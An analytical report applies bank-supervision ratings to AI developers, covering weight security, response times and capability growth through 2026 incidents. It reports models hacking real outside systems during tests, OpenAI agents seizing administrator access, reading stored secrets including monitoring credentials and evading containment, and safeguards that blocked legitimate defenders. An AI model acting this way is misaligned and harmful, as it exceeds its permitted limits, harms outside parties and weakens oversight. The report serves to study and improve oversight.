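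Banks often delay write-offs because they reduce reported capital, and developers have a similar reason to release a flawed model and hope that its safeguards work. An examiner should therefore count OpenAI's decision in its favour, even though it shows that the company trained a defective model.

Unlike a written-off loan, however, a shelved model can still do harm as long as somebody keeps the weights. If OpenAI has kept the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it no longer plans to release, anyone who stole them would get a model without any safeguards. The write-off is complete only when the developer deletes the weights or protects them as carefully as those of a model in use.

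About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports the company's statement that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. OpenAI may have reused some of the work, much as a bank recovers part of a bad debt. But a new version number does not show that the defect has gone, so the examiner would want the same scope tests repeated on the new model.

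The number of flags matters as well as the grade. Astra drew 34 serious flags in OpenAI's replayed tasks, a rate of 0.063 percent. At a hypothetical 10 million tasks a day, that rate would produce about 6,300 serious flags daily. A bank can reduce its risk by lending to thousands of unrelated borrowers, but a developer can't spread its risk by running more copies of one model, because every copy has the same defect.

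### Protection against theft

Security posture is how well a developer protects its models and systems against theft, sabotage and escape from their permitted limits. The usual scale for protection against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, and has five levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer can probably stop from stealing its weights.

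| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a modest effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

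The levels are useful to an examiner because they describe a result, and an outside team with a fixed budget could test at least the lower ones. The highest is hard to test because the attacker would have to be a state trying as hard as it can.

Developers mostly describe their security measures. For Astra, OpenAI reports encrypted checkpoints, tighter access controls, stricter isolation and monitoring of all internal use where the model can operate tools. Anthropic says it has hardened the environments where it trains and tests models, and that outside partners must now meet certain requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These steps probably help, but describing them does not establish which attackers they would stop. An examiner would have to commission an attack to find out.

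Some developers have said which attackers they aim to stop. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not states that single the company out. That would put its target near level 3. This was the company's own target rather than an independent finding, and it predates the models that have since proved most skilled at hacking.

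The models' hacking skill matters because a security level can fall while the defences stay the same. In AISI's test on the hardened network, a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, well within the budget of the amateur attacker RAND describes. The comparison is rough, given the caveats from AISI that Help Net Security lists: the simulated company was small, it had no security staff to respond, one important protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models also ran without the safeguards that a customer would encounter. Still, a developer whose defences stopped an attacker with $10,000 in 2024 can't assume they would stop one today. An examiner should ask when somebody last tested a claimed security level, and with which models.

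An outsider may also be able to use a model without stealing its weights. *Unauthorized Group Claimed to Have Gained Access to Anthropic's Restricted Mythos* relays a TechCrunch report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos, which Anthropic restricts because of its hacking ability. Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that its own systems had been breached. If the claim was true, the group could have used the model, but Anthropic could still have cut off the group's access, which it could not have done if the weights had been stolen.

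### Breaches during tests

RAND's security levels cover people who gain access to a developer's systems. Several of the most serious failures of 2026 involved models that escaped containment or, more often, models that a developer or tester had left connected to the internet.

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model was given a practice hacking exercise and was wrongly told in its prompt that it had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. The internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it realised they were real, though in most of Anthropic's reruns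 it carried on. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

Other companies' models have done similar things. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reported in August 2026 that AISI and another independent tester had found more cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to compromise outside systems and sometimes succeeded. According to Help Net Security, the Australian prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics portal and opened non-public files.

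Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. Its fuller assessment withdrew that description and found the models reckless as well as biased in their reasoning. Both accounts are partly right. The company believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and a better-behaved model would have stopped when it found itself on the real internet. Similarly, a bad loan often results from both a weak borrower and a bank that skipped its checks.

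One outside partner had built all four exercises, a concentration that an examiner who graded only the models would miss. Replacing Mythos 5 with a better model would fix one cause of the breach, but another mistake by the partner could still expose every model it tests.

### Where security belongs

Security affects at least three of the four components, and an examiner has to put it somewhere.

Security should not count as capital, because strong security could then make up for a thin safeguard margin or an empty compensation fund, and security can't compensate anyone after it has failed. Similarly, a bank doesn't count its vault as equity, even though the vault protects its cash. There is still a fair case for counting security as capital, since it helps protect the public from a model that is dangerous without safeguards, and a theft removes the whole safeguard margin at once.

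Security could be rated under liquidity, because nobody can recall stolen weights, and a developer with poor security may therefore lose the power to withdraw its own model. But security mainly determines whether something goes wrong, whereas liquidity is about what the developer can do next. A company might be able to shut down all its models within a minute even though it let somebody copy the weights a month ago.

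Under the FFIEC's 1996 definitions, security could belong to either asset quality or management. Examiners are to consider operating and other risks that may affect the value of a bank's assets, which supports placing it under asset quality. However, the internal controls that "safeguard assets" are listed under the management component. Security would fit naturally there in a full rating, but a comparison without a management component would then leave it out.

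Asset quality at an AI developer has to mean the condition of its models as sources of harm, so a dangerous model that is easy to steal is in poor condition. Theft does not damage a model in the way that default damages a loan, because the developer keeps its own copy and can go on selling it, and most of the harm falls on other people. But a rating that excluded theft for this reason would have to exclude nearly every other defect too. When Mythos 5 got into a security company's database, for example, the model was worth much the same to Anthropic as before.

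Asset quality is the best of the three, mainly because the right level of security depends on the model. A small model that could do little damage needs hardly any protection from spies, while Astra needs a great deal. An examiner can judge this only by reviewing each model individually, as with loan files. A simple rule would be to fail any model that would be dangerous without its safeguards and whose weights the developer can't protect from likely thieves.

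The asset quality grade would also affect the other components. Problem loans can lower a bank's grade for capital as well as asset quality, and weak security could likewise require a developer to keep a wider safety margin. For escapes, the strength of the isolation would count under asset quality, and the time taken to stop the model would count under liquidity. The file should still record behaviour and security separately, because a developer fixes behaviour by retraining the model and security by changing who and what can access it.

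## Liquidity: how fast a developer can stop or withdraw a system

A bank with sound loans can still fail within days if its depositors want their money and it can't raise the cash. An AI developer can run short of cash too, but it can also face a sudden need to stop a model that has started doing harm. Liquidity at a developer could therefore mean the ability to pay its bills or to stop its systems in time.

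### The Liquidity Coverage Ratio

The main international measure of a bank's short-term liquidity is the Liquidity Coverage Ratio (LCR):

LCR = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

The Basel Committee's *LCR20 Calculation* requires the ratio to be at least 100 percent in normal times. The numerator is cash and easily sold assets, which *LCR30 High-quality liquid assets* counts only if the bank has not pledged them. *LCR40 Cash inflows and outflows* defines the denominator as the cash the bank expects to pay out in a prescribed scenario minus the cash it expects to receive. In that scenario, some depositors leave, other lenders withdraw part of their funding, customers draw on unused credit lines, and a downgrade of up to three notches forces the bank to post more collateral.

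Suppose the invented bank, which has 10 in cash, would pay out 14 in the scenario and receive 2, for a net outflow of 12. If it has pledged all its bonds, its ratio is 10/12, or 83 percent. If it instead has 5 in unpledged government bonds, which count in full, the ratio is 15/12, or 125 percent.

The regulator writes the scenario, so a bank can't pass by choosing a mild one. In a crisis the bank may let its ratio fall below 100 percent, because the liquid assets are meant to be used. But it must notify its supervisors immediately if this happens or if it expects it to. Even so, 30 days is a long window, given that depositors withdrew $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day.

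### Cash against commitments

OpenAI expects to burn nearly $280 billion in cash by 2030, according to a Financial Times report that CNA carried in September 2026. Investors or lenders have to supply this money because the company spends more than it takes in.

If OpenAI burned that sum evenly over five years (an illustrative assumption), it would need about $4.7 billion a month. It could pass a 30-day test with $5 billion in the bank and still depend on investors for the remaining $275 billion. Thezvi's reading of Anthropic's filing suggests a similar pattern, with plenty of cash for the next month and much larger computing commitments in later years. A useful cash test for a developer would therefore have to cover years. The Basel Committee expects banks to supplement the LCR with their own tests over longer periods.

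A shortage of cash could weaken safety work. Monitoring uses computing that could otherwise serve customers, and a company that needs new investors every few months has a reason to show them a new model. At $56 billion a year, delaying all of OpenAI's plans by two weeks would use up about $2.2 billion, and delaying them by six months would use up $28 billion. A developer may decide that a pause is unnecessary because it can't afford one.

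However, a developer short of cash might train fewer large models, which would reduce the danger, while a rich one can pay to race faster. There is also little sign that a lack of money caused the main failures of 2026. OpenAI's staff, for example, appear to have misjudged the risk when they let a suspicious test continue in June.

Bankruptcy is a clearer concern because a failed developer still has its models' weights. Its creditors will want to sell them, and the people who guarded them may already have left. An examiner should ask for a plan to keep the weights secure for some months after the money runs out. Apart from bankruptcy, cash belongs in this component mainly because it lets a developer afford to stop a system.

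### A ratio for stopping harm

The operational version of liquidity is whether a developer can detect, halt, isolate or recall a system before the harm spreads. One way to measure it is to compare two times:

Operational ratio = time harm needs to spread ÷ response time

Response time runs from the start of harmful conduct to the moment the system stops. The coverage ratio is the time harm takes to spread divided by the response time. If harm takes 10 hours to spread and the developer responds in 5, the ratio is 200 percent. If the response takes 20 hours, the ratio is 50 percent and the developer is too late. No regulator uses this ratio, which is adapted from the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) for banks.

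Response time includes the time needed to notice the conduct, decide what to do about it and carry out the decision. Telling the victims is a separate task, because a developer can stop a model quickly but not tell them for months.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, is the best-documented test of how fast a developer can stop or withdraw a system. The times below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the date Hugging Face cut off access.

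| Event | Date (UTC) | Time since the first command |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 0 |
| They have administrator access across several clusters of machines | 12 July | Under 13 hours |
| Hugging Face cuts off their access | 13 July | About 2 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | 19 July, 12:03 | 7 days 20 hours |
| OpenAI begins to stop the test runs | 19 July, 17:37 | 8 days 1.5 hours |
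| OpenAI informs Hugging Face | 20 July | About 9 days |
| OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 25 July | About 14 days |
| OpenAI shuts down a copy it had overlooked | 29 July | About 18 days |

If administrator access counts as the harm to prevent, that harm took at most 13 hours to occur, while OpenAI took 193.5 hours to begin stopping the runs. The ratio is 13/193.5, or about 7 percent. OpenAI would have had to respond about 15 times faster to reach 100 percent.

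The result depends on when the clock starts. The agents had already reached the public internet, which they were not supposed to do, at 00:06 on 8 July. From then, the harm took about 101 hours and the response about 281, a ratio of 36 percent. Starting the clock earlier raises the ratio because it adds the same amount to both times. OpenAI fails with either starting point, but an examiner would have to fix one in advance, or developers would choose the one that gave them the best ratio.

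Hugging Face responded much faster. It cut off access between 32 and 56 hours after the first command, which gives a ratio of 23 to 41 percent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI tools. Because Hugging Face was the victim, its speed shouldn't count in OpenAI's favour.

OpenAI's alert was also partly luck. The agents triggered it by later attacking OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the break-in at Hugging Face. If they had left OpenAI's systems alone, the response time would have been even longer. The ratio has a general weakness, because an examiner can calculate it only for incidents that somebody eventually notices.

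OpenAI's own account is the main evidence for how it responded. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July, which ended six days before the alert. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, but CrowdStrike was also helping with the response.

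### Detection without a decision

The 19 July alert followed an earlier one on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using an internal software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI detected the problem two weeks before the attack but failed to decide on the right response. The test continued until the agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July. Responders then discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the message board mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

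A developer that stops a system promptly gains almost nothing if it restarts the system too soon. An examiner should therefore look at how quickly staff can stop a run, who can authorise a restart, and what evidence they need to do so.

The July response also began too slowly to contain the damage inside OpenAI. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. OpenAI began stopping the runs almost three hours after the agents read the secrets. The ratio for this harm is the 160 minutes from the alert to the harm divided by the 334 minutes from the alert to the first stops, or 48 percent.

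Under OpenAI's new procedure, monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. If staff can't conclusively call it a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. If monitors and staff each took the full 30 minutes and the pause took effect at once, the response would take an hour, and the same ratio would be 267 percent.

The new default matters more than the speed. In June, staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required them to pause the test unless they could show the alert was false, which they couldn't have done because the alert was genuine.

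OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company is judging its own monitor against an attack whose details it now knows. A future model might interfere with the monitor, and agents that hold the monitoring tool's credentials are well placed to try. OpenAI accepts in its report that models may attack the systems that control them. The company is developing a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, which would remove one cause of delay.

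Responders also had work to do after stopping the model. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. One group of agents, running on a different experimental model, had regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI later moved the main model's weights to restricted storage, but did not find and shut down the last running copy until 29 July. Response time should run until the last copy stops, although the date of the first shutdown is usually easier to find.

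### Telling the victims

OpenAI learned almost by accident that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts from OpenAI's conference talk that Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because of the attack. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

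OpenAI told Hugging Face about the intrusion on the day it made the connection. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts that notice roughly ten days after the intrusion. Most of the delay was a failure to detect the attack, so an examiner who called all of it late notification would misidentify the main problem.

Meanwhile, Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack without the attacker's logs. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that safeguards on American models at first hindered Hugging Face's responders, because the models could not distinguish them from an attacker. The responders turned to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, and ran it on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. Safeguards against misuse can therefore slow the response to an attack when they also block the defenders.

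The Medicare case had a much longer delay. An OpenAI agent gained access to a government Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. Those dates show only how long notification took, so they can't be used to calculate the operational ratio. Even if the agent left within minutes, a warning 84 days later is little help to officials who need to change passwords or check what an intruder opened.

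Banks must notify their supervisors immediately when they expect their liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) to fall below 100 percent, before anyone has lost money. A developer's equivalent duty would be to report when one of its systems exceeds its permitted limits, even if the developer doesn't yet know whom it has harmed. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have reported by 5 July, when it found that agents had taken over its server, and Hugging Face could have had a warning six days before the break-in.

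### Pauses in training

Developers also stopped work by choice in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a wider pause on all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least some work on its top models has probably resumed.

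Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are good evidence that both companies will accept some delay, which matters because Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short. They are weaker evidence of how either company would respond in an emergency, because a company can schedule a pause for a convenient time and keep the models it already sells in use. The stop on 20 September is more relevant to response time, but an examiner would need the exact time of the breach as well as the time of the stop.

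### Withdrawing a model from customers

The fastest known withdrawal of a major model followed a government order. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was removing access for everyone. It described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

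Anthropic cut off its American customers too because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*. A bank has a similar problem if its only liquid asset is a bond worth 30 times the cash it needs and it can't sell part of the bond. Liquidity includes the ability to cut off one group of users, because a developer will hesitate to withdraw a system if it has to withdraw it from everyone.

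The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) counts 19 days without access and warns business customers that the models returned with new safeguards and access changes.

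A developer has to be able to afford a stop as well as make it quickly, just as a liquid bank has to raise cash without ruinous losses. If the two models brought in a quarter of Anthropic's revenue (an invented share) and none of their customers switched to its other models, 19 days without them would have cost about $850 million at an annualised $65 billion. The true loss was probably smaller because Anthropic's other models stayed available. A developer that keeps an older, safer model ready for its customers can afford to withdraw the new one sooner.

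The order came from outside, so the case doesn't test whether a developer can detect a problem itself. Anthropic also disputed that there was much to detect. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but found that the method revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. If the company was right, customers lost the model for 19 days over a small risk. It still complied first and argued afterwards, as an emergency power requires.

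*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* follows Wills in giving that power to supervisors. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. In July, Eastland and Cook of Bloomberg described a White House plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies had complained that the government's interventions were improvised. An agreed procedure would probably also shorten response time, because a company can prepare for a lawful order it expects.

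### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled the computers that ran the model. A developer can't switch off a stolen copy, so the response time has no upper limit and the operational ratio is effectively zero.

The same is true of openly released weights, such as those of GLM 5.2. The developer's inability to switch the model off helped the defenders at Hugging Face, who had just been hindered by the safeguards on other companies' models, but it would help an attacker equally.

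A developer can therefore stop an open model only before releasing it. An examiner could still give a good liquidity grade to an open model that is too weak to do much damage, because there would be little reason to recall it. For a dangerous one, the operational ratio can't improve after release, however many staff the developer has on call. Others may slow the spread of harm by patching software or screening orders for dangerous materials, but the developer shouldn't get credit for their work.

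Protecting weights against theft belongs under asset quality, but how a developer handles a model after stopping it also affects liquidity. OpenAI removed the copies of its experimental model from their original locations, which leaves fewer places where someone could steal or restart it.

### Hughes's stress test

In a September 2026 Financial Times article, Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes proposed testing these abilities before an accident. He called for government supervisors inside each leading AI company, as at large banks. They would oversee stress tests using scenarios in which an AI system has taken control of, say, a power grid, a payment system or a transport network. The company would not see the scenarios beforehand, and would have to prove that its staff could override the system manually or shut it down.

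Hughes bases this on the annual tests of large American banks. He writes that the Federal Reserve keeps the scenarios secret so that banks can't rehearse. Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describes a more open procedure, in which the regulator typically gives the bank one or more scenarios, the bank supplies data, and the regulator's model estimates how the bank would fare. The Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) is a calculation about capital that estimates losses, revenues and how much capital would remain.

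Hughes wants something closer to a fire drill. Secrecy matters more for a drill than for a test of a bank's loans, because a bank can't easily replace its loans beforehand, whereas a developer could rehearse a single shutdown in an afternoon.

The proposal doesn't fully settle who would override the model. If a model is running part of a power grid, the developer can cut off the model, but only the grid's operators can take over the controls. A sudden shutdown might also cause a blackout. The test would therefore need to include the customer's staff, and in some scenarios a gradual handover should score higher than the fastest possible stop.

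Hughes gives no pass mark, but an examiner could use the operational ratio to set one. The examiner would set the time available, much as Basel prescribes the outflows in the LCR, and measure how long the company took to stop every copy of the system. The company would pass only if it finished within the limit. Thirteen hours, the time OpenAI's agents needed at Hugging Face, would be a generous limit for a cyberattack, since later models may be faster.

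The scenarios could also draw on the events of 2026. An examiner could send the staff on call an ambiguous alert like the one of 27 June and see whether they stop the run. Other scenarios could include a forgotten copy of the model or assume that the model already has the monitoring tool's passwords. The tests could use isolated copies so that a mistake would not disconnect real customers.

Hughes worries that assessors chosen and paid by the companies would have the same conflict of interest as credit rating agencies had before 2008. He prefers public supervisors and would move the chief inspector to another company after three years, whereas the OCC allows five years at a bank. The inspector should also choose the day without telling the company. The June alert, the first command at Hugging Face and the July alert all came on weekends.

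## Sensitivity: exposure to fast jumps in capability

A developer that can stop a model within an hour may still find that its next model is too capable for the existing safeguards. Banks face a similar problem when interest rates move quickly, and examiners grade their exposure under sensitivity to market risk. To do this, examiners need to know how much damage a rate change of a given size would do, but they don't need to predict the change.

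### How examiners shock a bank's interest rates

To calculate the effect of an interest-rate shock, the bank or its examiner assumes that rates rise by a set amount overnight, revalues what the bank owns and owes, and compares the loss with the bank's capital. The invented bank has capital of 8 and bonds worth 30 with a duration of 6, so each rise of one percentage point costs it about 1.8.

| Rise in rates | Loss on the bonds | Capital left | Share of capital used |
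|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.8 | 6.2 | 22.5% |
| 2 points | 3.6 | 4.4 | 45% |
| 4 points | 7.2 | 0.8 | 90% |

These illustrative figures cover only the bonds. Deposits usually offset part of the loss, because a bank that still pays depositors 1 percent when market rates are 5 percent has cheap funding. The offset disappears if depositors withdraw their money, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.

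If the bank instead held bonds with a duration of 2, a four-point rise would cost it 2.4 and leave capital of 5.6. The bank would be much less sensitive to the same shock.

In 1996 several commenters complained that the draft grades put too much emphasis on the absolute level of market risk. The FFIEC agreed and tied the grades to how much risk a bank can bear. Under the final definitions, a bank gets a 1 if its capital and earnings provide "substantial support" for the risk it takes, and a 5 if the risk is an imminent threat to its survival. A bank with plenty of capital can therefore take more market risk than a weaker bank and still get a better grade.

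### How much margin a burst of progress uses up

At an AI developer, the sudden change is a rise in capability, and it uses up the safety margin. The following formula does the same job as the bank calculation, though it doesn't come from a published source:

Margin used = rate of progress × (interval between tests + time to build safeguards) + jump

In a bad case, a model passes its test and the developer's models start to improve the next day. The developer finds out at the next test, and capability keeps rising during the time it takes to build stronger safeguards. Any sudden jump adds to that rise.

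Suppose a developer has a margin of two doublings, so its models would have to complete tasks four times as long to reach the threshold. It tests every 91 days and needs another 91 to build safeguards, 182 days in all. These numbers are invented, but the doubling times that follow are real estimates. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time of the time horizon from three different starting years. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, using METR's horizons at an 80 percent success rate. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave roughly four months.

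| Doubling time | Whose estimate | Margin used | Margin left | Left after a jump of one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | METR, models since 2019 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| 130.8 days | METR, models since 2023 | 1.39 | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| About 4 months | AISI and Anthropic | 1.49 | 0.51 | −0.49 |
| 88.6 days | METR, models since 2024 | 2.05 | −0.05 | −1.05 |

METR's three figures cover the same line of models and differ only in their start year. An examiner who uses the series since 2019 would find that the developer has used less than half its margin, but with the series since 2024 the whole margin is gone. The later start is more relevant to the next six months, but it relies on fewer models. For the series since 2023, METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which means between 1.1 and 1.7 doublings in six months. It gives no range for the series since 2024.

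The shortest estimate is probably also slightly too short. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. The margin left at that rate is therefore close to zero and could be slightly positive.

An examiner can have more confidence in how fast a developer uses its margin than in how much it had to begin with, because METR's doubling times are more reliable than its horizons. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for that uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If the human times were consistently wrong, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is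 1.2 doublings, or more than half the imaginary developer's margin.

### Newer estimates

METR's 20 November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), updates its work with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

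A more worrying estimate came two weeks earlier. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it managed from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the increase was 1.9-fold, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

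If time horizons had sped up by the same factor, the 88.6-day doubling time would have shrunk to about 47 days. The imaginary developer would then use 3.9 doublings in 182 days, almost twice its margin. This conversion is rough, because the index measures progress in points and nobody has shown that twice as many points means twice as many doublings. The mid-2026 estimates of the horizon doubling time, at about four months, don't show this acceleration either.

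METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of its reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. The earlier rate may have been unusually low, which would make the later one look faster. On the other hand, progress could speed up further if AI takes over more of the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. At 1.4, the same translation gives a doubling time of 63 days and uses 2.9 doublings.

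The formula also gives the longest interval a developer can allow between tests. With a margin of two doublings, 91 days to build safeguards and a doubling time of 88.6 days, that interval is 2 × 88.6 − 91, or 86 days. If the doubling time fell to 47 days, the interval would be about 2 days. No tester could work that fast, since one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

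More frequent testing therefore stops helping at some point, and a developer has to shorten the delay between a test and the safeguards that follow it. If it builds its next set of safeguards before a test shows they are needed, the exposed period falls from 182 days to 91, and the margin used at 88.6 days falls from 2.05 to 1.03. The developer would risk paying for safeguards it doesn't yet need, much as a bank may buy a hedge against a rise in rates that never comes.

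### Where a shock can come from

The most obvious source of a fast jump in capability is the developer's own next model. The developer chooses when to train it and can test it before anyone else uses it, so this shock should be the easiest to prepare for. An examiner would still have to look at unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that the acceleration METR found came from internal models, the latest of which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. A test schedule that starts at public release would miss much of the period when staff are already using the model.

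Even outside reviewers with good access can publish their findings late. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. At one doubling every 88.6 days, capability would have doubled 1.3 times by then.

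**Better tools around an existing model** can raise its capability without any training. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory. The model scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9 percent with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. Because the tests were on the same day, the difference shows how much a harness can add to a model rather than progress over time.

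Tests are harder to schedule for this kind of shock. If customers discover a better harness the week after a test, the developer may not notice the gain until the next test, when the public has already been using the more capable combination for weeks. In the formula, this gain counts as part of the jump. An examiner could estimate its size by testing each model with both the standard harness and the best one available, though the next harness might be better still.

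**A rival's release** puts pressure on the developer to release sooner, with less testing and unfinished safeguards, even though it doesn't change what the developer's own models can do. Less testing means a larger allowance for error, so the developer starts with a smaller margin. Suppose a rushed test could miss half a doubling. The imaginary developer would then have a margin of 1.5 doublings. Growth at METR's rate since 2023 would use up 1.39 of those in 182 days, and a small jump would use up the remaining 0.11.

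Of the three, a rival's release most resembles a rise in interest rates, because it comes from outside and affects many companies at once. A developer that responds by releasing early puts the same pressure on everybody else.

### The evidence that capability jumps

A capability jump is a rise in capability clearly larger than expected from the recent trend. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appear to show a large one. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July, and Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness in September, less than six months after the launch.

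However, percentage scores on a single benchmark exaggerate sudden change. If most of the puzzles are about equally hard, a steadily improving model fails nearly all of them until its ability reaches that level, and then soon solves most of them. ARC-AGI-3 was also new, so there was no earlier trend for its scores to exceed.

Cyber skills provide somewhat better evidence, because they bear directly on a threshold and testers have tracked them for longer. AISI found in May that results on its cyber tasks were above the earlier trend. In its later test, GPT-6 Astra took over a hardened network that had stopped GPT-5.6 Sol. That test has the same problem as the puzzles, since on a single difficult task a moderate gain in skill can turn complete failure into complete success. Whether the gain was moderate or large may not matter much to a defender, though, because the newer model can take over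 the network either way.

By contrast, Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The trend since September 2024 had been about 14 points a year, so a forecaster would have expected the best model to score close to what Astra did.

Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration in several measures of capability that began when reasoning models arrived in 2024. It warns that its measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

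These results are compatible because a sudden gain in one skill moves an index that combines many benchmarks only a little. Thresholds concern particular skills, such as attacking computer systems or designing a weapon. An examiner should therefore set the size of the jump separately for each threshold, and should not set any to zero just because the index is steady.

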